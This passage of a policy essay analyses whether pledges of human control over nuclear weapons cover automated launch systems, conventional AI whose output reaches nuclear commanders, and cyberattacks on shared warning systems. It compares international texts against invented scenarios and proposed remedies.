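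In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe Dead Hand as fundamentally defensive and warn that a state could instead use automation to protect a conquest. They don't recommend this, because a false alarm or a hacker could start a war, and leaders may not want to give up personal control. The triggering condition in their story would also be very dangerous in practice, since a program would have to distinguish a deployment of strike aircraft from a training flight.

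Automated threats also undermine the argument from advance decision. Such a threat works best if the leader can't call off the launch, because an enemy might otherwise expect the leader to back down. A government could defend its system by saying that it has an off switch, but this would weaken the threat. Denying that there was a switch would mean admitting that no human controlled the launch. The government would also struggle to tell its enemies one thing and its treaty partners another, since they are often the same governments.

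The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair brought it to wide public attention only in 1993. Because a system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, the secrecy suggests that Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter mainly to guarantee retaliation or to reassure themselves.

### The verdicts

In the table, "kept" means the arrangement would meet the standard of a pledge that covers it, and "broken" means it would not. The machine appears twice because a fixed rule and a program that judges for itself lead to different answers.

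| Arrangement | US–China formula | Three-power formula | 2022 US Posture Review | Section 1638(b) | UK Defence AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer decides under pre-delegation | covered, kept | covered, kept | arguable | uncovered | arguable |
| An officer carries out a standing order | covered, kept | covered, kept | covered, kept | uncovered | covered, kept |
| A machine launches by a fixed rule | arguable | covered, broken | covered, broken | arguable | arguable |
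| A machine judges that an attack is real and launches | covered, broken | covered, broken | covered, broken | covered, broken | covered, broken |

The US–China formula is better read as ruling out both a machine that launches by a fixed rule and one that judges for itself, because the decision to use nuclear weapons includes deciding that the moment has come. Whether it covers the fixed-rule machine is arguable, though, because it mentions the decision and not its execution. A government could reasonably claim that the leader made the decision when switching the system on, and that the launch merely carried it out. Even on that reading, the formula would exclude a machine that judged for itself.

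Claiming that the leader decided in advance does not make an automated launch consistent with the three-power formula or the Posture Review. The launch would still execute the leader's decision, and both texts require a human for the actions critical to executing it. Neither text requires the decision to be recent.

Section 1638 applies only to AI, so it does not cover officers who have been given launch authority in advance. It may also not cover a version of Perimeter without officers, which could perhaps work without AI, using little more than a few sensors and a switch.

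Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no pledge of this kind. In its report to the NPT conference a few months later, Russia gave human judgement "a decisive role" in all nuclear matters. Perimeter as the Soviet Union built it could meet that standard, since nothing would launch unless the officers in the bunker acted. Russia could even try to argue that the automated threat against Estonia's allies meets it, because Putin's choice to switch the system on was the decisive one.

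## Command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

Conventional forces also use much of the equipment that nuclear commanders rely on. The satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also help crews shoot down conventional missiles. Most of the pledges apply to decisions about nuclear use, so they may not cover AI that a military installs for a conventional purpose, even when its output reaches nuclear commanders.

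Analysts call this mixing "entanglement", and James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done much of the research on it. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses the word for shared sensors and networks, missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, bases that host both kinds of force, and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones.

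### What the forces share

The warning satellites, the radars and the DF-26 missile in the table come from Acton and colleagues. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) adds the communications satellites, the Chinese command network and the power supplies. It is a joint study by Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, whose teams went through the English and Chinese texts together word by word.

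| System | Conventional job | Nuclear job |
|---|---|---|
| US early-warning satellites | alert defences against conventional missiles | detect a nuclear attack |
| Russian early-warning radars | track objects in space | detect a nuclear attack |
| Communications satellites | carry ordinary military traffic | connect nuclear forces |
| China's DF-26 missile | carry a conventional warhead | carry a nuclear warhead |
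| Command network of China's missile force (possibly shared) | direct conventional missiles | direct nuclear missiles |
| Power supplies | run bases and networks | run nuclear command centres |

Nuclear and conventional forces have come to share more command systems over time. Until the mid-1980s, the United States used its warning satellites only to detect nuclear-armed missiles, according to Acton in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) adds that the United States saved money after the Cold War by keeping fewer spare systems. He also writes that Chinese, Russian and American doctrines all envisage attacks on shared systems in a conventional war.

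New weapons can increase the amount of equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Ground radars can hardly detect long-range hypersonic gliders, so if the United States deployed conventional ones, Russia would need its warning satellites to detect them. American commanders would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

The Pentagon also plans to link sensors and communications across all the armed services through a system called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Levite and colleagues report that defence officials expected this system to be "intertwined" with nuclear command. The Pentagon's 2026 request for software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data and feeds automated command systems also suggests that it wants to connect its networks.

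An adversary can't easily tell which parts of these command systems are nuclear. The Diplomat's *Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control and the ‘Non-Nuclear Strategic Attack’* (2020) observed that the United States publishes no list of its nuclear and non-nuclear military satellites. China may have a reason to keep its nuclear and conventional missile forces mixed, since Acton and colleagues think separating them could weaken its ability to deter American attacks on the conventional ones.

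### The flagged missiles

Suppose an American regional command in the Pacific buys a program to help protect ships and air bases. The program combines satellite images, radar and intercepted radio signals to find mobile missile launchers. It also flags any missile that might be nuclear, so that crews will fire extra interceptors at it.

1. A war begins, and China moves its DF-26 launchers out of their bases.
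2. The program flags twelve of them as nuclear, because their convoys resemble those of nuclear units.
3. The joined-up network copies the flags to the displays at Strategic Command.
4. Six of the twelve launchers fire towards Guam. Satellites and radars both detect the missiles, and officers report an attack with high confidence.
5. The president hears that six nuclear missiles are heading for American territory. All six carry conventional warheads.

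The usual protection against false alarms doesn't help here, because the sensors have detected a real missile. Neither infrared nor radar can show what is inside its warhead. Acton (2020) warns in *Is It a Nuke?* that nuclear weapons are getting harder to tell from conventional ones, especially before launch.

The flag may also have been quite reasonable in its original setting. A crew that wants to keep its losses as low as possible should flag a missile when

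chance that it is nuclear > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false flag and *M* is the cost of missing a nuclear missile. If missing one is 99 times as bad as wasting some interceptors, the threshold is 1%. A missile with a 2% chance of being nuclear deserves the flag, and the extra interceptors are money well spent. But an officer at Strategic Command who sees only the word "nuclear" will probably take it to mean much more than 2%. The program could work exactly as its designers intended and still mislead the president.

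Software of this kind might equally prevent the mistake. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese respondents to Sisson, thinks it is often technically infeasible to tell conventional from nuclear delivery systems. He proposes combining data across domains to help leaders judge whether an activation has a nuclear purpose. A program that reported a 2% chance that an activation was nuclear, instead of labeling it "nuclear", would provide some of that help. The number and the reasons for it would have to reach the president's briefing.

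#### Does "informing" reach it?

The three-power formula covers actions "critical to informing" a nuclear decision, regardless of why a military bought the program involved. The flag informs the president, and a wrong flag could change the decision before anyone caught the error. This is good reason to think that Britain, France and the United States have promised human control over the flag.

A government lawyer could reply that the program acted to help defend ships, and that an officer informed the president by reading the flag and passing it on, so a human was involved. This reply is reasonable enough to leave the flag in the "arguable" column, but it fails if the network puts the flag into the president's briefing automatically, because then no officer has acted.

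Even a government that accepted the wider reading of the pledge would find it hard to keep. A regional command that buys ship-defence software has no reason to ask whether the software meets a nuclear pledge, and the officials who review nuclear software may never hear of the purchase. The software might become relevant to nuclear decisions only years later, when engineers connect two networks, and possibly nobody would notice that the pledge now applied to it.

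The US–China statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons covers the flag only if "the decision" includes the information that feeds into it. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, also distinguishes the statement's narrow scope from the use of AI within nuclear command.

### The blinded satellites

Suppose China fires conventional missiles at American bases in Japan, and US warning satellites are helping the defenders shoot them down. A Chinese commander approves an automated cyber operation to stop the satellites from helping.

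1. The program searches the American missile-defence network for weak points and finds that the regional batteries depend on one ground station for their satellite data.
2. It shuts down the station's processing computers. The same computers handle warning of nuclear attack.
3. American officers lose much of their infrared coverage in the middle of a war with a nuclear-armed state.
4. Some of them conclude that China is preparing a nuclear strike and wants to blind the United States first.
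5. The president orders attacks on cyber and anti-satellite units deep inside China, and issues a nuclear threat.
6. China fears for its nuclear missiles and disperses the mobile ones, which American analysts read as further preparation for nuclear use.

The ground station and the program are invented, but Acton and colleagues describe the mechanism, which they call "misinterpreted warning". In their example, an adversary attacks early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, and Washington might mistake this for an attempt to disable US homeland defences. Levite and colleagues also list attacks on shared systems "without any intention to affect their nuclear functionality" among their four most worrying scenarios.

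How alarming the blackout should be depends on whether the satellites also serve non-nuclear purposes. An article in War on the Rocks points out that if they served only nuclear purposes, an enemy would have only one reason to attack them. For example, suppose that before the blackout the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack was 1%, and that if China were planning one, it would blind the satellites 95% of the time.

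| If China has no nuclear plans, it blinds the satellites in | Chance of a nuclear attack after the blackout |
|---|---|
| 1% of such wars (purely nuclear satellites) | about 49% |
| 50% of such wars (shared satellites) | about 2% |

These numbers are also invented, but they show how wrong an officer could be if they assumed that shared satellites served only nuclear forces. They also support Acton's simplest proposal, to make commanders aware that an attack on shared equipment may have a conventional motive.

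Awareness wouldn't remove the pressure to act. Acton and colleagues describe a second danger, the "damage-limitation window". If a war with China turned nuclear, the United States would want to destroy as many Chinese missiles as possible before they were launched. It would need satellites and good communications to find mobile launchers. An adviser who thought a nuclear attack only 2% likely might still urge the president to act before those systems were lost.

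#### What automation adds

Human operators could make the same mistake. Levite and colleagues warn that officials who run cyber operations and those who run nuclear command tend to work in separate, secretive communities, so an attacker may not know that a system has a nuclear role. The victim also can't easily tell spying from sabotage, because the same access allows both.

A human team that reached a ground station might stop to ask what else the station did. A program told to disable the regional defences would have no reason to stop unless somebody had also told it what to avoid, and nobody can list all of an enemy's secret nuclear systems. The program might also disable the station before a supervisor had read its report.

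The danger may be greater when the United States is the attacker. If China uses one network for conventional and nuclear missiles, an American program that attacked the conventional side could cut Beijing off from its nuclear forces. Acton and colleagues report that China and Russia already fear an American conventional strike on their nuclear weapons, whereas the United States had little reason to fear being disarmed. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering launch under attack, at least during a crisis. If its network were failing, a Chinese leader with that option would have a motive to launch the missiles while orders could still get through.

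Fear of cyberattack could also lead a state to undo safeguards in peacetime. Levite and colleagues think a state worried about its command links might adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority to local forces.

#### The Russian radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations, at Armavir in southern Russia and near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia used such radars to watch Ukrainian missiles and drones. An American official said that the sites had not supported Russia's war, and worried that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Officials from two friendly governments therefore disagreed about whether the radars had a conventional role.

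Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an attack hit military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia did not use them, so an attack on a warning system does not automatically lead to escalation.

This offers little reassurance, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers could hardly have read its drones as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack, and Russia had other radars. They could more easily read the same damage by American drones during a war with NATO as the start of a nuclear attack. Su and colleagues note that AI-enabled conventional weapons give even states without nuclear weapons new ways to disable an adversary's systems, and that nuclear-armed states have begun to include such threats in their doctrines.

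### Does any pledge reach the attack?

The US–China pledge doesn't cover a conventional Chinese strike on a target chosen by a computer program, because the Chinese commander made no decision to use nuclear weapons. If the American president then ordered a nuclear strike, a human would have made that decision. Both governments could keep the pledge in full and still have a nuclear war that started with a program's choice of target.

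The three-power formula probably doesn't cover a British or American attack that blinds an enemy's satellites. The formula refers to "sovereign decisions" without saying whose, and such an attack would affect how well informed the enemy's leaders are, so perhaps it could count as an action "critical to informing" their decision. But "informing" someone doesn't normally mean depriving them of information, and the three governments described their promise as long-standing policy, which surely concerned their own decisions. The Posture Review rules out the broader reading for the United States by naming the president.

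China's white paper comes closest to covering attacks on these systems, because it promises human control over "all relevant weapons systems", not only nuclear ones. An armed drone that selected a radar as its target by itself would breach that promise. It is less clear whether a cyber program counts as a weapons system. Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" might include an attack on another country's nuclear warning system, but Russia promises only that human judgement will play "a decisive role".

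| Act | US–China formula | Three-power formula | 2022 US Posture Review | Section 1638(b) | China's white paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional program flags missiles as nuclear, and an officer passes the flag on | arguable | arguable | arguable | uncovered | arguable |
| A network puts the flag in the leader's briefing automatically | arguable | covered | covered | uncovered | arguable |
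| A cyber program disables an adversary's warning system | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | arguable |
| An armed drone selects a warning radar and attacks it | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | covered |
| A program tells the victim's leader that the blackout means a nuclear attack | arguable | covered | covered | uncovered | arguable |

The last row describes the victim's best protection. An American program that interpreted the blackout for the president would be doing attack assessment, and the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for that. The promise covers only how Americans interpret the attack and does not limit the attacker.

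### Missile defence

Most of the pledges also leave out automated missile defence, since firing a conventional interceptor isn't nuclear use. President Trump announced a large expansion of American defences, the "Golden Dome for America", in January 2025, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. His order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles while their engines were still burning. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and an interceptor needs some of that time to reach its target, so a person would have little time to approve each shot.

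A false alarm in such a system could reach nuclear command. Suppose the software mistakes a space launch for an attack and fires at it. Officers would then receive a warning from the satellites and a report that missile defences had engaged the target. The report would seem to confirm the warning, even though both came from the same data.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) describes a Chinese view that AI could help the United States find China's nuclear forces and improve US missile defences through better warning. A conventional attack might then destroy most of China's missiles, and the defences might stop the rest. A promise about who gives the nuclear order does not address this fear, because the United States would not need to use nuclear weapons.

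### "Conventional AI has its own rules"

A defender of the pledges could say that they were never meant to cover conventional AI, for which governments have separate rules, and that a nuclear pledge covering every radar, drone and cyber tool would be impossible to apply. Much of this is right. The separate rules do exist, and some are more detailed than anything in the nuclear pledges.

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement, realistic testing and senior review of certain new weapons. It would apply to a drone that selected radars by itself. But it doesn't apply to the program that blinds the satellites, because it exempts cyber capabilities, or to the one that flags the launchers, because that program isn't a weapon. The directive also aims to prevent unintended engagements, but an attack on a shared radar may be deliberate.

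The law of armed conflict applies to all these attacks, whether or not AI is involved. A radar that guides conventional defences is normally a lawful target. The law protects civilians from excessive harm, but it isn't clear that a commander must count the harm from an enemy's mistaken nuclear response.

The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 is wider, covering decision-support software as well as weapons. It asks for testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Those measures would help with both programs, but neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, international talks on autonomous weapons have given noticeably less attention to the nuclear risks of such weapons and of decision-support software.

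Cyber operations have their own approval rules, most of them secret. Levite and colleagues describe American procedures with clear lines of authority, but also a 2018 presidential directive that reportedly eased approval for operations below the level of "use of force". They recommend that every cyber operation pass five reviews: political, technical, operational, legal, and one of what intelligence would be lost if the operation were discovered. A government could adopt these reviews unilaterally and in secret.

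The US government had little guidance to manage or constrain AI in nuclear command in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) found none, although section 1638, a one-sentence policy, had been law for some months. A program that starts on the conventional side and later informs nuclear commanders can therefore pass through both the conventional and the nuclear rules without anyone checking the connection.

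### What US and Chinese experts proposed in September 2026

Two participants in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University addressed this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before President Xi visited Washington. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their proposals.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command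 systems autonomously. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

Both proposals would cover something that the existing US–China promise doesn't, but they leave a human free to order the attack. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, had gone further in his reply to Sisson, suggesting a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. His version would forbid an AI-enabled attack even if a general had approved it, but would still allow a conventional bombing of the same ground station.

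All three proposals depend on knowing what counts as nuclear command. The commander who blinded the satellites thought he was attacking regional missile defences, and a rule about nuclear systems would not have stopped him if he did not know that the station was shared. Levite and colleagues considered three solutions in 2021. The two countries could agree on a general description of core nuclear systems, exchange lists of them, or tell each other whenever they found an intruder in one of these systems and expect the intruder to leave. Chinese participants generally welcomed such restraints, while most American experts found them inadvisable or impractical.

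The third solution is attractive because neither side has to reveal its secrets in advance. It would help against a slow intrusion by spies, but not much against a program that shuts down a station in seconds.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the summit's more general outcome. In its account of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broad enough to include a cyber program but doesn't mention nuclear command. In its own account, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

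In the blinded-satellite scenario, a working communication channel could be more useful than another promise, because China could tell Washington within minutes that it had meant to disable only the regional defences. American officers might not believe it, but they would at least have a conventional explanation to consider. The existing military hotline's record isn't encouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023, and says officials in Beijing won't talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

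## Broader wordings and why nuclear-armed states resist them

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for human control of the whole of nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

In the first numbered paragraph, the Assembly demands human "control and oversight" over all NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means the demand also covers ordinary automation. The paragraph has no threshold like "critical", so it covers a filter that hides missile tracks as well as a launch computer. But it applies only to NC3, so it doesn't cover an intelligence program elsewhere in the military, even if the program's output reaches the president. The three-power formula goes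 further on this point.

The Assembly's text is broad in scope but sets a loose standard for human control. Control over a *system* may mean only that somebody can switch it off, and oversight doesn't require anyone to approve anything. An officer who only watched the warning software might meet the Assembly's standard, but would not meet the Posture Review's requirement for a human "in the loop". Some supporters took the text to require more. Zimbabwe (2025) explained its vote as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control".

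The second paragraph may have bothered the nuclear-armed states more. The Assembly uses it to urge "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control, to rule out AI systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report to international forums on how they are doing this. The reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which aren't "nuclear-weapon States" under the NPT, could say the paragraph doesn't apply to them. The resolution is not binding, and Mexico, which introduced it, told the committee it created no new mechanism.

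The Assembly also put the subject on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session, but it is unclear whether that session produced a follow-up resolution. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported a separate United Nations effort that October on military AI in general.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine states that voted against: six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the other three nuclear-armed states abstained and summarize what China and Pakistan said. The Western states' reasons come from *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), which France delivered for all three allies, and Russia's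 come from UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | against | the text does not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI |
| Russia | against | premature, no agreed definitions, and a matter mainly for states with nuclear weapons |
| Israel, North Korea | against | none in their speeches of 30 October 2025, which dealt with other drafts |
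| China | abstained | similar to the reasons of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | abstained | ignores risks outside NC3, and differences in how states run NC3 and what they disclose |
| India | abstained | none in its speech of 30 October 2025 |

The complaint about AI's benefits can't be the whole explanation. Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint but voted in favour, while Japan cited the need for balance and abstained, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) and the record of the earlier meeting. The resolution doesn't forbid any use of AI that keeps a human in control, and its preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament.

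The three Western powers also did not object to broad wording as such. They repeated the three-power formula in the same statement, and a year earlier they and Pakistan had endorsed nearly the same words in the Blueprint for Action. 80/23 differed in that a majority of states without nuclear weapons was making the demands, and was asking for published policies that it could later quote back. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against new expectations of this kind. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at an Indian think tank, similarly attributes the opposition to those states' fear of future commitments that would limit their strategy.

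The American vote may also reflect a wider policy. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. Arms Control Today quotes the American objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection to 80/23 was probably to its nuclear subject.

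Russia's objection is more substantial. It argued that states shouldn't separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability, meaning the overall balance of nuclear forces, missile defences and the conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its command system in the first minutes of a war will automate more, whatever the Assembly demands. But this is a reason to discuss both, and the United States and China issued a joint statement on human control without settling anything else.

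Pakistan made the unusual complaint that the resolution is too narrow. The case of the flagged missiles supports that complaint, because the program that misled the president belonged to a conventional command.

### A list of functions

A government could avoid arguing over the word "critical" by naming the jobs that AI may and may not do. None has published such a list. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, come close when they contrast low-stakes tasks, such as making communications more efficient, with high-stakes ones, such as formulating strike recommendations. An invented list might look like this:

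| Function | Status for AI |
|---|---|
| Authorizing nuclear use, or launching | closed |
| Comparing the codes in a launch message | closed, unless a crew also compares them |
| Setting the grade of confidence in a warning | closed |
| Filtering missile tracks | open, if officers can see every track the program doubts |
| Shortening the list of options | open, if planners can see what the program dropped |
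| Estimating damage in peacetime, scheduling maintenance | open |

The main advantage is that an official buying software could look up the answer rather than having to decide what "informing" means, as they would under the present pledges.

Software doesn't divide neatly into functions, however. The Pentagon's planned sensor-fusion program would filter data, combine it, attach a confidence score and name the likely attacker. A contractor could describe this as filtering, an "open" function, while a critic could describe it as judging confidence, a "closed" one, and each would be partly right. A list would also need updating as the technology changed, and Saltini and Pan count bans on particular kinds of AI among the fixed rules that become outdated.

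Agreement between governments would be harder still. ORF reproduces a comparison by Saltini of how the United States, China and Russia discuss AI in nuclear command. American sources present AI as a way to improve warning and attack assessment, Chinese sources as a way to improve strategic warning and command decisions, and Russian sources as a way to detect threats faster and support planning for retaliation. A strict list would prohibit these uses. Governments would accept conditions such as "if officers can see every track" more readily than outright bans, and for a filter on infrared data, such conditions would remove most of the danger.

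### "Extended" meaningful human control

Instead of listing jobs, a pledge could demand more of the human in all of them. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, take the standard that lawyers developed for autonomous weapons and extend it to software that only gives advice. The people who receive the advice must be in a position to:

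- assess whether what the program claims to perceive is true;
- form a considered, well-informed judgement of its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter its information and advice.

Amoroso and colleagues reason from three roles they give the human: to catch the machine's failures, to carry responsibility, and to act as a moral agent. For advisory software, they put most weight on the first. A person without the time or means to catch a failure can't perform that role, so their signature is only a "façade" of control. The officer who confirms an attack in five seconds without opening the data would therefore fail in that role, unless they already knew enough to judge the claim.

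To put this into practice, they propose displays that slow people down at high-stakes points, clear assignment of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism, not just familiarity with the equipment. They would prefer a treaty but would otherwise turn to national doctrine and military manuals.

Amoroso and colleagues also challenge the usual case for AI in early warning, that it saves time. A program with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong about a critical alarm, so officers have to check its output, and an opaque program takes longer to check. Suppose that software cuts an assessment from three minutes to thirty seconds, but officers then need four minutes to verify the result. The president would lose a minute and a half. This loss is only a possibility, because they offer no measurements and officers could do some of the checking while the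 emergency conference assembles. But a claim of minutes saved is incomplete until someone has also timed the checking.

Nuclear-armed states have a reason to reject this standard. A president with six minutes to decide can hardly form a considered judgement, with or without AI. The standard would therefore count against launching under attack at all, at least when a program supplies the warning. Its supporters may see that as a merit, but a government that wants to keep the option of a prompt launch could not honestly accept it.

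### One accidental launch in ten million years

Saltini and Pan would regulate the result, an approach they borrow from the safety rules for civil nuclear power, where American regulators moved from prescribing equipment towards setting targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates the approach with a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever device the maker chooses. In 1986 it set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation.

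For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states first agree that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear use. The states could then adopt a measurable limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year. A state would estimate its risk with an event tree, which starts from one fault and traces whether each safeguard stops it. Saltini and Pan describe such a tree for a program that generates false threat data, but give no numbers. The figures here are assumptions.

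| Step | Assumed figure | Risk per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| A program reports a false threat | 0.01 a year | 1 in 100 |
| Backup systems miss the error | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Operators miss it too | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A launch follows | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |

The system only just reaches the limit, and small changes push it well over.

| Change | Risk per year | Compared with the limit |
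|---|---|---|
| Operators miss half of the errors that reach them | 1 in 2 million | 5 times |
| False threat reports come once a decade, not once a century | 1 in 1 million | 10 times |
| The backups share the fault and always miss it | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |

The operators' error rate could plausibly rise fivefold if they have come to trust the software. One false report a century is also an optimistic assumption, since American warning computers produced three in seven months in 1979 and 1980. The last row again reflects the problem of shared software, where one fault can defeat several safeguards together. The figures can be multiplied only if each is the chance of failure *given* that the earlier safeguards have failed.

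The limit also applies to all causes of accidental launch combined, so if ten faults each carried the risk in the first table, the total would be ten times too high. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the limit, the worldwide risk would be nearly one in a million a year.

Testing could establish only some of the figures needed to show that a real system complies. About 300 independent, realistic tests without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that backups miss fewer than 1% of errors, and about 30 would be enough for the operators' 10%. Establishing the rate of false reports with the same confidence would take some 300 years of operation without one. The final figure, the chance that a leader launches on a false warning, depends on who the leader is and what else is happening at the time, so drills can't measure it. Eighty years without an accidental launch rule out, at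 the same confidence, only a yearly risk above roughly 4%.

Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They say that such methods handle human and organizational failings poorly, that regulators therefore still require layers of backup, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would be worthwhile even then, because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. That seems right. The tree is more useful for finding the weakest safeguard than for certifying a numerical estimate of the risk.

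### The remedies applied to the gaps

The table covers cases from warning, planning, advance authority and shared systems.

| Act | Resolution 80/23 | Invented function list | Extended meaningful human control | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program hides tracks it considers false | covered | covered | covered | uncovered |
| A program sets the grade of confidence | covered | covered | covered | covered |
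| A program discards thirty-seven plans | arguable | covered | covered | uncovered |
| A machine launches by a fixed rule | covered | arguable | arguable | covered |
| A conventional program flags missiles as nuclear | arguable | arguable | covered | covered |
| A cyber program blinds an adversary's satellites | arguable | uncovered | arguable | arguable |

The numerical limit does not cover the first row because a wrongly hidden track means a missed attack, not an accidental launch. A state trying only to meet the limit could make its warning system report less and less. Up to a point that would be welcome, but no military would accept it without a second limit on missed attacks.

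The limit also doesn't cover the case of the president who is shown three plans. The attack is real and the president intends to strike, so the strike is not accidental, even if a smaller plan would have served better. Extended meaningful human control covers this case best, because nobody can make a well-informed judgement about a list of plans without knowing what the program left out. Resolution 80/23 covers planning software if NC3 includes planning, which it does in American usage but may not in Chinese usage.

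The ranking reverses for advance authority. An automatic launch system offers no advice to assess, so a standard for advisory software barely applies, though the older standard for autonomous weapons might. A function list written for AI may not cover a system made of a few sensors wired to a switch. The resolution does cover it, because the resolution doesn't depend on the technology and nobody oversees a system that fires after its leaders are dead. The limit would cover the system's mistakes. If faults satisfy the launch conditions on one day in 100,000, as assumed earlier, the yearly risk is about 36,000 times the limit. With an officer who stops nine false triggers in ten, it is still about 3,600 times the limit.

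Another advantage of the limit is that it also counts accidental launches by human officers. None of the other three would restrain a president who gave launch authority to every submarine captain. But a reliable enough launch machine could meet the limit with no human involved, which is presumably why Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to build on their promise of human control instead of replacing it.

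Most of these remedies fail when systems are shared. An event tree can include a false flag from a ship-defence program, but only if somebody knows the program is connected. It can also include an attack on the satellites, but the probability then depends on an enemy's plans. If China's cyber program provoked a mistaken American launch, the accident would count against the American limit, and China could truthfully report that its own forces were as safe as ever. The resolution might cover the attack, because a state whose warning computers stop working has lost control of them, though its title suggests it is about AI that states put into their own systems. The third item in the list from Amoroso and colleagues, evaluating the real-world effects of acting on advice, comes closest to what the Chinese commander needed. The commander might have chosen another target if required to find out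 what else the ground station did.

### The case for narrow wording

Governments have respectable reasons to promise less. Every officer can understand "A human decides on nuclear use," and a general ordered to build an automatic launch system could cite it in refusing. Nobody could cite "control and oversight over systems" in that way until lawyers had worked out what it meant. The narrow wording is very clear in typical cases, though less so in borderline ones such as the fixed-rule machine.

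Narrow wording has also attracted states that broader wording didn't. China joined the United States in the Lima statement two months after declining the Blueprint, and the United States dropped the nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration to attract more support. But four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint with the broad formula in it. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the ambition in the draft of 80/23, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway. The A Coruña declaration contained no nuclear sentence, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The sponsor and the forum seem to matter about as much as the scope of the wording.

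A pledge also matters more when it rules out something the signatory might otherwise do. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to plan to let AI order a launch, but several want to use AI in warning and planning. The narrow promise therefore required them to give up little. It still has some value as a restraint on future leaders, who may find an automatic launch system more attractive than today's leaders do if they fear a disarming strike.

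The need for secrecy is a serious objection to a detailed function list, because an enemy who learned that one program sets the grade of confidence would know exactly what to deceive. The objection is much weaker against resolution 80/23, which leaves reporting voluntary and makes an exception for national security. A state could also publish a numerical limit and keep its event tree secret, though foreigners would then have to take the result on trust. Saltini and Pan point out that foreigners already have to trust promises of human control, which nobody has a simple way to verify.

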